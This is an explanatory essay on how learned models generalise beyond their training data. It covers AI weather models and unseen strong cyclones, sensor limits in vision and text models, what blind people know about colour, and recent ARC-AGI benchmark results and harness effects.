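Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to 5, and stronger ones have lower pressure at the centre. The researchers removed every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant removing all cyclones of Category 3 or above. This left out a quarter of the data, so they also trained control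 networks on a set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones.

They then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. The networks trained on all the data predicted the storms fairly well, though a little too weak, and so did the controls. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storms would almost stop strengthening at around 988 hPa, and their typical forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken.

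Averaging cannot explain this difference, because all the networks had the same design and training objective. The networks trained without strong cyclones scored as well as the others on common measures of global weather and the paths of the cyclones, so these measures did not reveal the problem.

The training data for these networks still included pressures below 988 hPa, because it kept storms outside the tropics, which often reach them. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Low pressure also goes with strong wind much more consistently in the tropics. Training on pressures this low was therefore not enough, because they came from a different kind of storm.

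The researchers also trained networks on data that excluded strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks correctly predicted that all the test cyclones in that region would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They usually did worse than the networks trained on all the data, but did about as well for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms.

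When FourCastNet was trained only on weaker cyclones, it failed to predict Category 5 cyclones, which were stronger than any in its training data. Training on strong Pacific cyclones allowed it to partly transfer the pattern to Category 5 cyclones in the Atlantic.

### Rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about as much as the airport usually gets in a year and a half. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that another station in the country recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours. A model trained only on Dubai's past weather would have had no example of such a storm.

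In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this storm to distinguish extrapolation from what they call *translocation*, which means applying what a model learned in one region to a different region. GraphCast predicted the rain well, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that learned models can handle an unprecedented local event if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. One storm is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the experiment with the two ocean regions.

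StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms, challenges the cyclone result more directly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) left out the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated many storms in the missing range. However, it received the start of each missing storm's rainfall and a setting for extreme storms, and it had to produce a range of possible storms, not predict which one would happen. A model could therefore succeed at this task and still fail to warn of a particular Category 5 cyclone.

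### Right place, wrong strength

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of probabilistic models on cyclones, covering 178 storms. The researchers turned each model's forecasts into a map of where the cyclone was likely to be, then scored the map by the probability density it gave to the cyclone's actual position. FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast beat it on 78 per cent.

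This is a clear success for learned models, but the researchers left out 12 of that year's 53 storms because too few forecasts contained an identifiable cyclone. They also tested only cyclones that really formed, so false alarms did not count. The result is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path and such winds are common in the training data. Even the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths well.

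FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. Averaging is probably not the main cause, because each forecast from the learned models represents one possible outcome. The models had also trained on strong cyclones, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain the underestimates.

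Their training data are a more likely cause. ERA5's grid cells are about 28 km wide at the equator, too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds around a cyclone's centre, and ERA5 is known to underestimate those winds. Google later fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but their predicted cyclones were still closer in strength to ERA5's. A finer grid seems to help with some other extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a regional learned model with a 6 km grid. It predicted extreme rain from *atmospheric rivers*, long bands of moist air, better than both ECMWF's model and the 31 km learned model it was based on.

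### Would adding the equations help?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether FourCastNet's forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, the force pulling air towards the low-pressure centre roughly balances the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. In a stronger cyclone, Z rises more steeply away from the centre, so the wind must be faster.

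The cyclones in ERA5 obeyed this law, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre. Networks trained on all the data followed the law no better than those trained without strong cyclones, yet they predicted the storms much more accurately. Breaking the law therefore doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, and the researchers doubt that enforcing it would be enough to make up for the storms missing from the training data.

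Models can also learn some physical relationships without being given them. In Chalumeau and colleagues' test, GenCast and FGN reproduced the tendency for lower pressure to go with stronger wind almost as closely as the operational analysis, with rank correlations of −0.84 and −0.83, compared with −0.88 for the analysis. FGN did this even though its training scored each variable and location separately, so the score did not directly require wind and pressure to be consistent with each other.

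### Combining physics and learning

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that hybrids of physics and learning produced some of the largest and most consistent gains on extreme weather. Some hybrids use learning to correct a physics-based model's output, while others couple learned forecasts with a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models better on record-breaking weather, but they excluded preprints, so their review did not include the October studies of probabilistic models.

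Wessel and colleagues tested a simple correction of this kind. From past forecasts at each location, they fitted a formula for the expected temperature:

μ = a + b · m + seasonal terms

Here m is the physics-based ensemble's average forecast, and a and b correct its usual errors. A similar formula adjusted the forecasts' spread. The correction reduced the share of heat records that were above every forecast in the ensemble from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about the same as for FGN. But three days ahead the corrected ensemble predicted records about 39 per cent more often than they occurred, and its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned models.

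A little learning can therefore correct many of a physics-based model's errors. There is less evidence that built-in physics can fix a learned model's failure to extrapolate. NeuralGCM combines learned components with equations for the atmosphere's motion, but Sun and colleagues caution against assuming that such hybrids can handle unseen storms until someone has shown it. The obvious test is to train NeuralGCM without strong cyclones, as they did with FourCastNet. If it then predicted Category 5 storms, that would be good evidence that built-in equations help models extrapolate.

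Physics can also help without being built into the network. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate cyclones stronger than any in the historical data, then adding them to the training set so the network has examples of the extremes it needs to predict. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for record-breaking weather in general. The simulated storms would have to fit realistically into the surrounding weather, though, and the network would learn any errors in the simulations.

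## How do sensors limit what a learner can perceive and learn?

The grid cells in the ERA5 weather dataset are too wide to capture the strongest winds around a cyclone. A model trained only on ERA5 therefore cannot learn how strong those winds are, and more years of the same data would not help. Every learner is limited in this way by its *sensor*, whatever turns states of the world into its inputs, such as an eye, a camera, a scanner or, for a language model, written text.

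A model can fail at a task because the sensor never recorded the necessary information, because an early part of the model discarded it, or because a new device records the same things differently and the model misreads them. In each case the user sees only a wrong answer, which is easy to blame on missing knowledge or too little training.

### Two fabrics that look the same to a camera

We can treat a sensor as a function s that gives a reading s(w) for each state of the world w. The learner's answer is then some function f of the reading. If two states w₁ and w₂ produce the same reading, the learner has to give the same answer for both:

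s(w₁) = s(w₂), so f(s(w₁)) = f(s(w₂))

This is true for any f, so it applies to an untrained network, a perfectly trained one, and a person who has only the same readings.

An ordinary colour camera reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number is a total over a range of wavelengths, so different mixtures of light can give the same number. Suppose a wool fabric and a cotton fabric match in green and blue, and the photographs are too blurred to show the weave. The red number is the total light from two bands of wavelengths, and daylight is equally strong in both.

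| Fabric | Share of band 1 reflected | Share of band 2 reflected | Red reading in daylight | Red reading under a lamp with twice as much light in band 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wool | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 |
| Cotton | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

In daylight the two fabrics give identical readings. If 60 per cent of the samples are wool and 40 per cent are cotton, a program that says "wool" with probability q will be right with probability

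0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is largest when q = 1. The best possible program always says "wool" and is right 60 per cent of the time. A million labelled photographs would only tell it more exactly that the share of wool is 60 per cent. (In Locatello's proof about size and colour, by contrast, labels could have solved the problem.)

Built-in knowledge can improve the guess. A program trained on only five labelled samples will have had more cotton than wool about 32 per cent of the time. If it always names the fabric that was more common in those samples, its average accuracy is about 54 per cent. A program with the built-in knowledge that wool is more common is 60 per cent accurate from the first photograph. But no knowledge of fabrics can raise its accuracy above 60 per cent, because wool and cotton look the same in the photographs. In a shop where only 40 per cent of the samples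 were wool, the same built-in knowledge would reduce its accuracy to 40 per cent.

A second photograph under the lamp solves the problem, since the readings are 1.4 and 1.2. The lamp has to change the balance between the bands, because a lamp twice as bright in both would give 1.6 for both fabrics. A learner that can act on the world can often get such a reading for itself, as a shopper does by carrying cloth to the window.

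Average scores can hide this kind of blindness. Suppose one photograph in ten shows these two fabrics, and the program is right about 60 per cent of those and all of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96 per cent, and its makers might conclude that it recognises wool very well.

Some human eyes merge colours in much the same way. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, red-green colour blindness affects around 8 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women of European descent, and people with the condition may confuse red with brown or pink with grey. A driver with this condition can still obey a traffic light by using a different kind of information, the position of the lamp.

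One way to test whether a sensor caused a failure is to check whether any other learner can get the answer from the same readings. The sensor did not cause the video models' failures in the Flip Test, because Gemini 4 Argon could usually answer from the same pictures.

### Pictures that CLIP treats as alike

Many models that answer questions about pictures use a visual encoder to turn the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that works from those lists. If w is the scene, s the camera, e the encoder and f the language model, the answer is f(e(s(w))), so the language model can't use a detail that the camera missed or the encoder dropped.

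Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for such losses in CLIP, which most open models of the time used as their encoder. They searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP described almost identically but that DINOv2, the image model trained without labels, described differently. Their measure was the cosine similarity between two lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

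Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers kept pairs of pictures that scored above 0.95 with CLIP and below 0.6 with DINOv2. Both networks received the same pixels, so the camera had recorded the difference that DINOv2 detected.

They then chose 150 pairs and wrote a simple question for each, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the 300 questions correctly. As in the Flip Test, a model scored on a pair only if it was right about both pictures, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. The gap is slightly exaggerated because the human figure counts single questions rather than pairs. If people's mistakes were spread at random, they would have got both questions right for about 92 per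 cent of the pairs.

The likely cause is CLIP's training, which rewards it for matching pictures to captions, and few captions mention which way a dog is facing. Dropping such details is often useful, since a bird recogniser should give a robin the same name whichever way it faces. It causes problems only when a later task needs those details.

Larger versions of CLIP did not reliably do better. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds and tested ten versions on 15 pairs of each. Bigger networks and more data helped with only two kinds, colour and the state an object is in. The largest version, with about 5 billion weights, matched 33 per cent of all the pairs to the right descriptions, while one with a fifth as many weights matched 39 per cent. The scores for individual kinds are very rough because each is based on only 15 pairs.

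Two lists with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by an angle of about 18 degrees, so a language model could in principle learn to use the small difference between them. To see how much the encoder mattered, the researchers gave an open model, LLaVA, the DINOv2 lists as well as the CLIP ones. Its score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent of the pairs, and it did not get worse at following instructions. The same change raised the score of a newer version, LLaVA-1.5, from 24.7 to 28.0 per cent. Giving the original LLaVA sharper pictures instead raised its score only to 6.0 per cent.

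These scores support the remedy less than they seem to, because none is clearly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. LLaVA's rise from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent could mean only that it gave the same answer for both pictures less often, without being right more often.

The researchers chose the pairs because CLIP confused them, so the pairs also can't be used to estimate how often encoders lose details in ordinary use. All the models tested date from 2023, so Gemini 4 Argon's success on the Flip Test, which also depends on small differences between pictures, is better evidence about current models. This result covers only one model and one kind of detail, but it makes it hard to argue that models combining vision with language must lose fine visual detail.

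### A new scanner and a dark night

*Sensor shift* is a change between training and use in the device that records the inputs, or in its settings. Suppose a program marks a spot on a medical scan as suspicious if its brightness is above 100. The hospital then buys a scanner that turns each old reading r into a new one:

r′ = 0.8r + 10

A suspicious spot that used to read 110 now reads 98, and the program misses it. The patient and the disease are the same as before. Staff can correct the error by scanning two test objects of known brightness, which is enough to work out the formula, and then converting every new reading back:

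r = (r′ − 10) / 0.8

The correction is perfect because every old reading corresponds to exactly one new reading. A network could also learn the correction if its training included labelled scans from both machines.

Low light destroys information. A camera in effect counts particles of light, and a count that averages N varies randomly by about √N. If a deer reflects 10 per cent more light than the bushes behind it, a pixel might collect about 10,000 particles from the bushes and 11,000 from the deer by day. The difference of 1,000 is roughly ten times the random variation. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are about 100 and 110, and the difference is no larger than the variation.

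Brightening the dark picture a hundredfold would multiply the random variation as well as the difference. Averaging blocks of 100 pixels would reduce the variation tenfold and make the deer visible again, but would also blur anything smaller than a block. Too much light also loses information. Once pixels reach their maximum value, a white bird and the even brighter snow behind it get the same number, and no formula can separate them afterwards.

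In practice, a change of device usually comes with other changes. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97 per cent accurate on pictures like those it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36 per cent on other collections from the same region.

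The new collections could differ in cameras, background, viewing angle, distance and the mix of animals, so this drop does not measure sensor shift. To isolate the camera's effect, researchers would have to photograph the same animals at the same moment with two kinds of camera placed side by side.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also report that standard scores can be a poor guide to which model will work best. In one study of birds in flocks, the models that scored highest at locating body parts were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. In tests on skin lesions and brain scans, a network's initial accuracy did not predict how well it performed on deliberately altered images. They conclude that most if not all current measures of whether a model will transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses.

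That claim goes beyond their evidence, which is a few striking cases, and the 36 per cent is the worst result, not a typical one. Their practical advice does not depend on the claim. They want researchers to publish the exact test images behind an accuracy figure and provide tools that let users try a model on their own pictures before relying on it. For example, a hospital that tested its program on 200 scans from the new machine would soon notice the missing spots.

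### What software can repair

Training on data from many devices is the simplest precaution, and it works best when the new device resembles one of the old ones. It can still fail, as the wildlife network shows. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also has its own type of scanner, a network may even learn to predict disease from the look of that scanner's images.

*Domain adaptation* uses unlabelled pictures from the new device. In one common version, a network learns to name what is in the old pictures while also learning to represent the old and new pictures so that a second network cannot tell which device they came from. The hope is that this removes only the differences between devices.

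This can fail badly if the patients differ too. Suppose 10 per cent of the old hospital's scans show disease, compared with 50 per cent of the new hospital's, and the program labels all the old scans correctly. If training makes the two sets of descriptions indistinguishable, the program will find disease in only 10 per cent of the new scans, so it must miss the disease in at least 40 of every 100 new patients. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* calls such damage *negative transfer*. It describes a network that was trained on product photographs and then adapted to everyday ones. The network's accuracy on the everyday photographs fell by 10 per cent because lighting, angles and backgrounds differed too much.

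Labelled examples from the new device are safer because they show directly which new readings go with which answers. They take more work to collect, and they still can't help the learner distinguish situations that produce the same reading. Any correction g is applied to the sensor's output, so if s(w₁) = s(w₂), then g(s(w₁)) = g(s(w₂)).

Programs that sharpen a blurred scan or clean up a dark photograph can remove distortion that follows a known pattern, but they cannot recover a signal the sensor did not record. Where the signal is missing, they fill in whatever usually appeared in similar training pictures. The result may look convincing and still show healthy tissue where there is a rare tumour. Recovering the missing information requires another reading, with a longer exposure, another kind of scan or a lamp of a different colour.

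### Text as a sensor

For a language model that trains only on text, the sensor includes the people who wrote that text. When somebody sees a fruit and writes "red", the exact shade is lost. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) points out that a cherry and a raspberry are both red, and that lions and elephants are both large. A single sentence therefore records very little of what its writer saw. But a model trains on a huge number of sentences, written by people who noticed different things, and together these may distinguish objects that a single sentence would describe in the same way.

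Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models' ratings of words with people's. The human ratings came from two large surveys, which used scales such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands with it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google, to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales. The models' initial responses were that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

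For each scale, they compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that agreement with the model was lower.

| Kind of scale | Examples | Cases in which the model did about as well as a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sensory nor motor | Pleasantness, size, ease of picturing | 16 of 28 |
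| Sensory | Smell, touch, hearing | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Use of hands, feet or mouth | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement, but the ratings cannot distinguish between them. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or such knowledge may depend more heavily on having a body. The first would be a limit of ordinary text, which more detailed descriptions might reduce.

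All the successes on sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which did about as well as a person on four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor ones. That makes a fixed barrier less likely. The researchers believe that GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on pictures, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so this only suggests that adding pictures as a second sensor helped. It seems to have helped a little beyond vision, since agreement on touch also improved, and people learn about shape from both sight and touch.

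These models date from 2023, but the researchers found similar results with DeepSeek-V3, a later open model. A more recent study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), shows that the form of the question matters a great deal. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In one task, a model listed four things it associated with each of 293 words. Another model then sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere word associations.

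People's lists contained far more emotions and inner states, while the models' lists tended towards word associations. Across words, the best correlation between a model's mix of item types and people's was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

But when the researchers asked the same models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or touch, the best correlation with people was 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. Much of the information had therefore reached the models after all, and they did not use it as people do when they wrote freely. A model's unusual answers are thus poor evidence that its training data lacked something. (Many of these models had also trained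 on pictures, so the study does not measure what text alone can carry.)

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth offer another way to find out what language can convey, because no other sense detects colour. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts notes that blind adults know, for example, that red is closer to orange than to green. The philosopher John Locke expected less. He thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might take "yellow" to be a texture.

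Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort 30 animals, named on cards, into groups by shape, skin texture or colour. The correlation between blind and sighted participants' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted participants put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo. Blind participants did not form these groups.

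The researchers conclude that blind people work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than mainly by remembering descriptions. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but cannot infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have known colour best, because sighted people described it more consistently than any other feature.

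The errors fit this explanation. Blind people's colour groups partly followed the evolutionary relationships between the animals (a correlation of 0.21), while sighted people's did not. General knowledge of animals thus helped them in the same way that knowing the share of wool helped the fabric program, producing good guesses only where appearance depends on kind. Touch may also have helped, since a blind person can handle a cat or a toy elephant but can't feel its colour.

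Language can also teach blind people rules about which kinds of object share a colour. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But they were just as good at judging that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they made similar judgements about invented objects. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

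Both people and models can know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. The language models that rated words well but listed different associations showed a similar pattern.

How does text carry information about colour? van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, studied ratings from sighted and blind people of how well nine colour words fit scales such as cold to hot. They trained a simple program on a collection of fiction. It gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and they scored blue on the scale from cold to hot as

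score = cos(hot − cold, blue)

Here each word stands for its list, and a higher score means that blue is closer to hot. These scores predicted both groups' ratings, though slightly less well for blind people.

Text can convey a connection that no single sentence states. The program learned that blue is cold mostly from words that go with both, such as "ice", rather than from sentences like "his lips were blue with cold". When the researchers removed every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, about 1 per cent of the text, the predictions hardly changed. Removing the sentences that contained linking words people had suggested, such as "ice", made the predictions much worse. That took out 31 per cent of the text, but the amount is probably not the reason, because another version lost 80 per cent and its predictions worsened less.

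Language seems to convey some associations only weakly. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people did.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours 60 manufactured things were likely to have. Half of the things benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half don't need to be, such as an instruction manual. Sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of other sighted people, 0.59 with those of blind people and 0.50 with those of GPT-4.

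Blind people appeared to reason from what an object is for. One explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. GPT-4 also gave more colours to things that benefit from them, and the difference was about as large as it was for people.

The researchers describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classed a GPT-4 from the same months of 2023 as trained on both text and pictures. If Xu and colleagues are right, the result is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. The results from blind participants are better evidence on that point, though these people also had touch, hearing and years of conversation in which they could ask questions.

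Hauptman and colleagues think that people infer colours from intuitive theories about why things are made the way they are. Nativists might say the beginnings of such theories are innate, but the experiment does not test this, and GPT-4 gave much the same pattern of answers after learning from data. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4 had learned something like a theory of what objects are for or had drawn on a vast number of descriptions of similar things.

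## Can recent models solve tasks designed to be unlike their training data?

A model can't rely as easily on descriptions of similar things when it faces tasks that nobody has written about. The best-known collections of such tasks are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Leading language models failed nearly all of the second benchmark in May 2025, but one got a perfect score on the third in November 2026.

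### Skill relative to preparation

A company can raise a program's skill at chess by building in more knowledge of chess or by giving it more practice games. Its skill at chess therefore tells us little about how it would cope with a game it had never played. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. In simplified form, each new task contributes

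(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and we average this over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is greater when the task differs more from what the learner has prepared for. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same task, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the first scores 50 times higher, because it divides by 20 instead of 1,000.

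One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficiency at new tasks covers everything people mean by intelligence. That is a fair doubt about the word "intelligence", but nativists and empiricists disagree about the efficiency itself.

A test that compares people with machines on this measure has to control for what they already know. A puzzle about kitchens, for example, would favour anyone who has used a kitchen. Chollet therefore designed the ARC puzzles to require only core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects and number, which he believes people have innately. The test works just as well if people learn this in infancy, since every adult still has the knowledge. A machine that starts without it has to acquire it to solve the puzzles.

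### A puzzle with two possible rules

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format of the original puzzles. Each uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Two to six demonstrations each pair an input grid with the correct output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a simple invented example on a black background.

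| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First demonstration | A vertical red bar of two cells on the left, a vertical blue bar of three cells on the right | Only the blue bar |
| Second demonstration | A green square of four cells on the left, a single blue cell on the right | Only the green square |
| Test | A red L-shape of five cells, and six yellow cells that do not touch each other | ? |

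The second demonstration rules out "keep whatever is blue" and "keep whatever is on the right". The remaining rules are "keep the largest object", which leaves the red L, and "keep the most common colour", which leaves the six yellow cells. Most people would probably choose the red L, because they see touching cells of one colour as one object. A third demonstration could rule out the colour rule, but with so few examples the solver usually needs a preference like this.

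A language model typically receives the grid as rows of digits, so the three cells of the blue bar appear on three separate lines of text, and the model has to work out that they touch. Guessing is hopeless, because even a 10 by 10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible colourings.

### From 3 per cent to 100 per cent

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced in March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. This does not mean that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. The winner of the 2025 competition, which strictly limits computing power, scored 24 per cent. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

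ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying actions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
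| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Astra has two scores for September because ARC Prize tested it with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's results table does not show which harness produced the October and November scores. GPT-6's score of 99.95 per cent is close to Astra's higher score, so the later scores may also come from the more favourable harness.

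### What the model keeps between moves

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score at each reasoning level a user can select.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
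| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Longer reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness, although "none" oddly beat "low". It hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. It also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the scores come from different harnesses.

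TNW's comparison is right, but its title overstates the result. With the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and conversation shortening for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. The model's weights had not changed, so extra training cannot explain the improvement.

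The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, though it still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard one.

### Writing programs and testing them

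Long reasoning alone cannot explain the progress on ARC-AGI-2, because o3 already reasoned at length and failed almost every puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) singled out *refinement loops* as the new development of that year. In a refinement loop, a system proposes an answer or a short program, checks it, and uses the errors to make a better one.

In the example above, a program might group touching cells of the same colour, count the cells in each group and erase all but the largest group. The system can run this program on both demonstrations and revise it if the results don't match the correct outputs. But a program that keeps the most common colour would also produce the correct outputs for both demonstrations, so the system cannot tell which rule is right by testing alone.

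In ARC-AGI-3, a player can get more evidence by acting. The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs, won first place in an open-source ARC Prize contest that closed in June 2026. It uses a small language model that turns the state of the game into Python variables, writes and runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to fight and to predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened.

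The 62.7 and 99.9 per cent scores do not come from that test. In the Standard harness, Astra kept track of the game in its own shorthand, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

### Training during the test

Some systems also change their weights to suit the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains on the ordinary training puzzles and the demonstrations from the test puzzles, but not the test puzzles' answers. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

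Cognizant's model has 75 million weights and was also trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the same public set and about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Neither system learned from internet text, so their knowledge of objects and shapes had to come from the puzzles and their designs. Both designs include each cell's position in two dimensions, which is a modest piece of built-in knowledge about space.

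These results show how much a system can achieve by practising one kind of puzzle. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a solver has to recombine concepts but doesn't need any wholly new ones. Both systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests much of what they learned was specific to the first benchmark.

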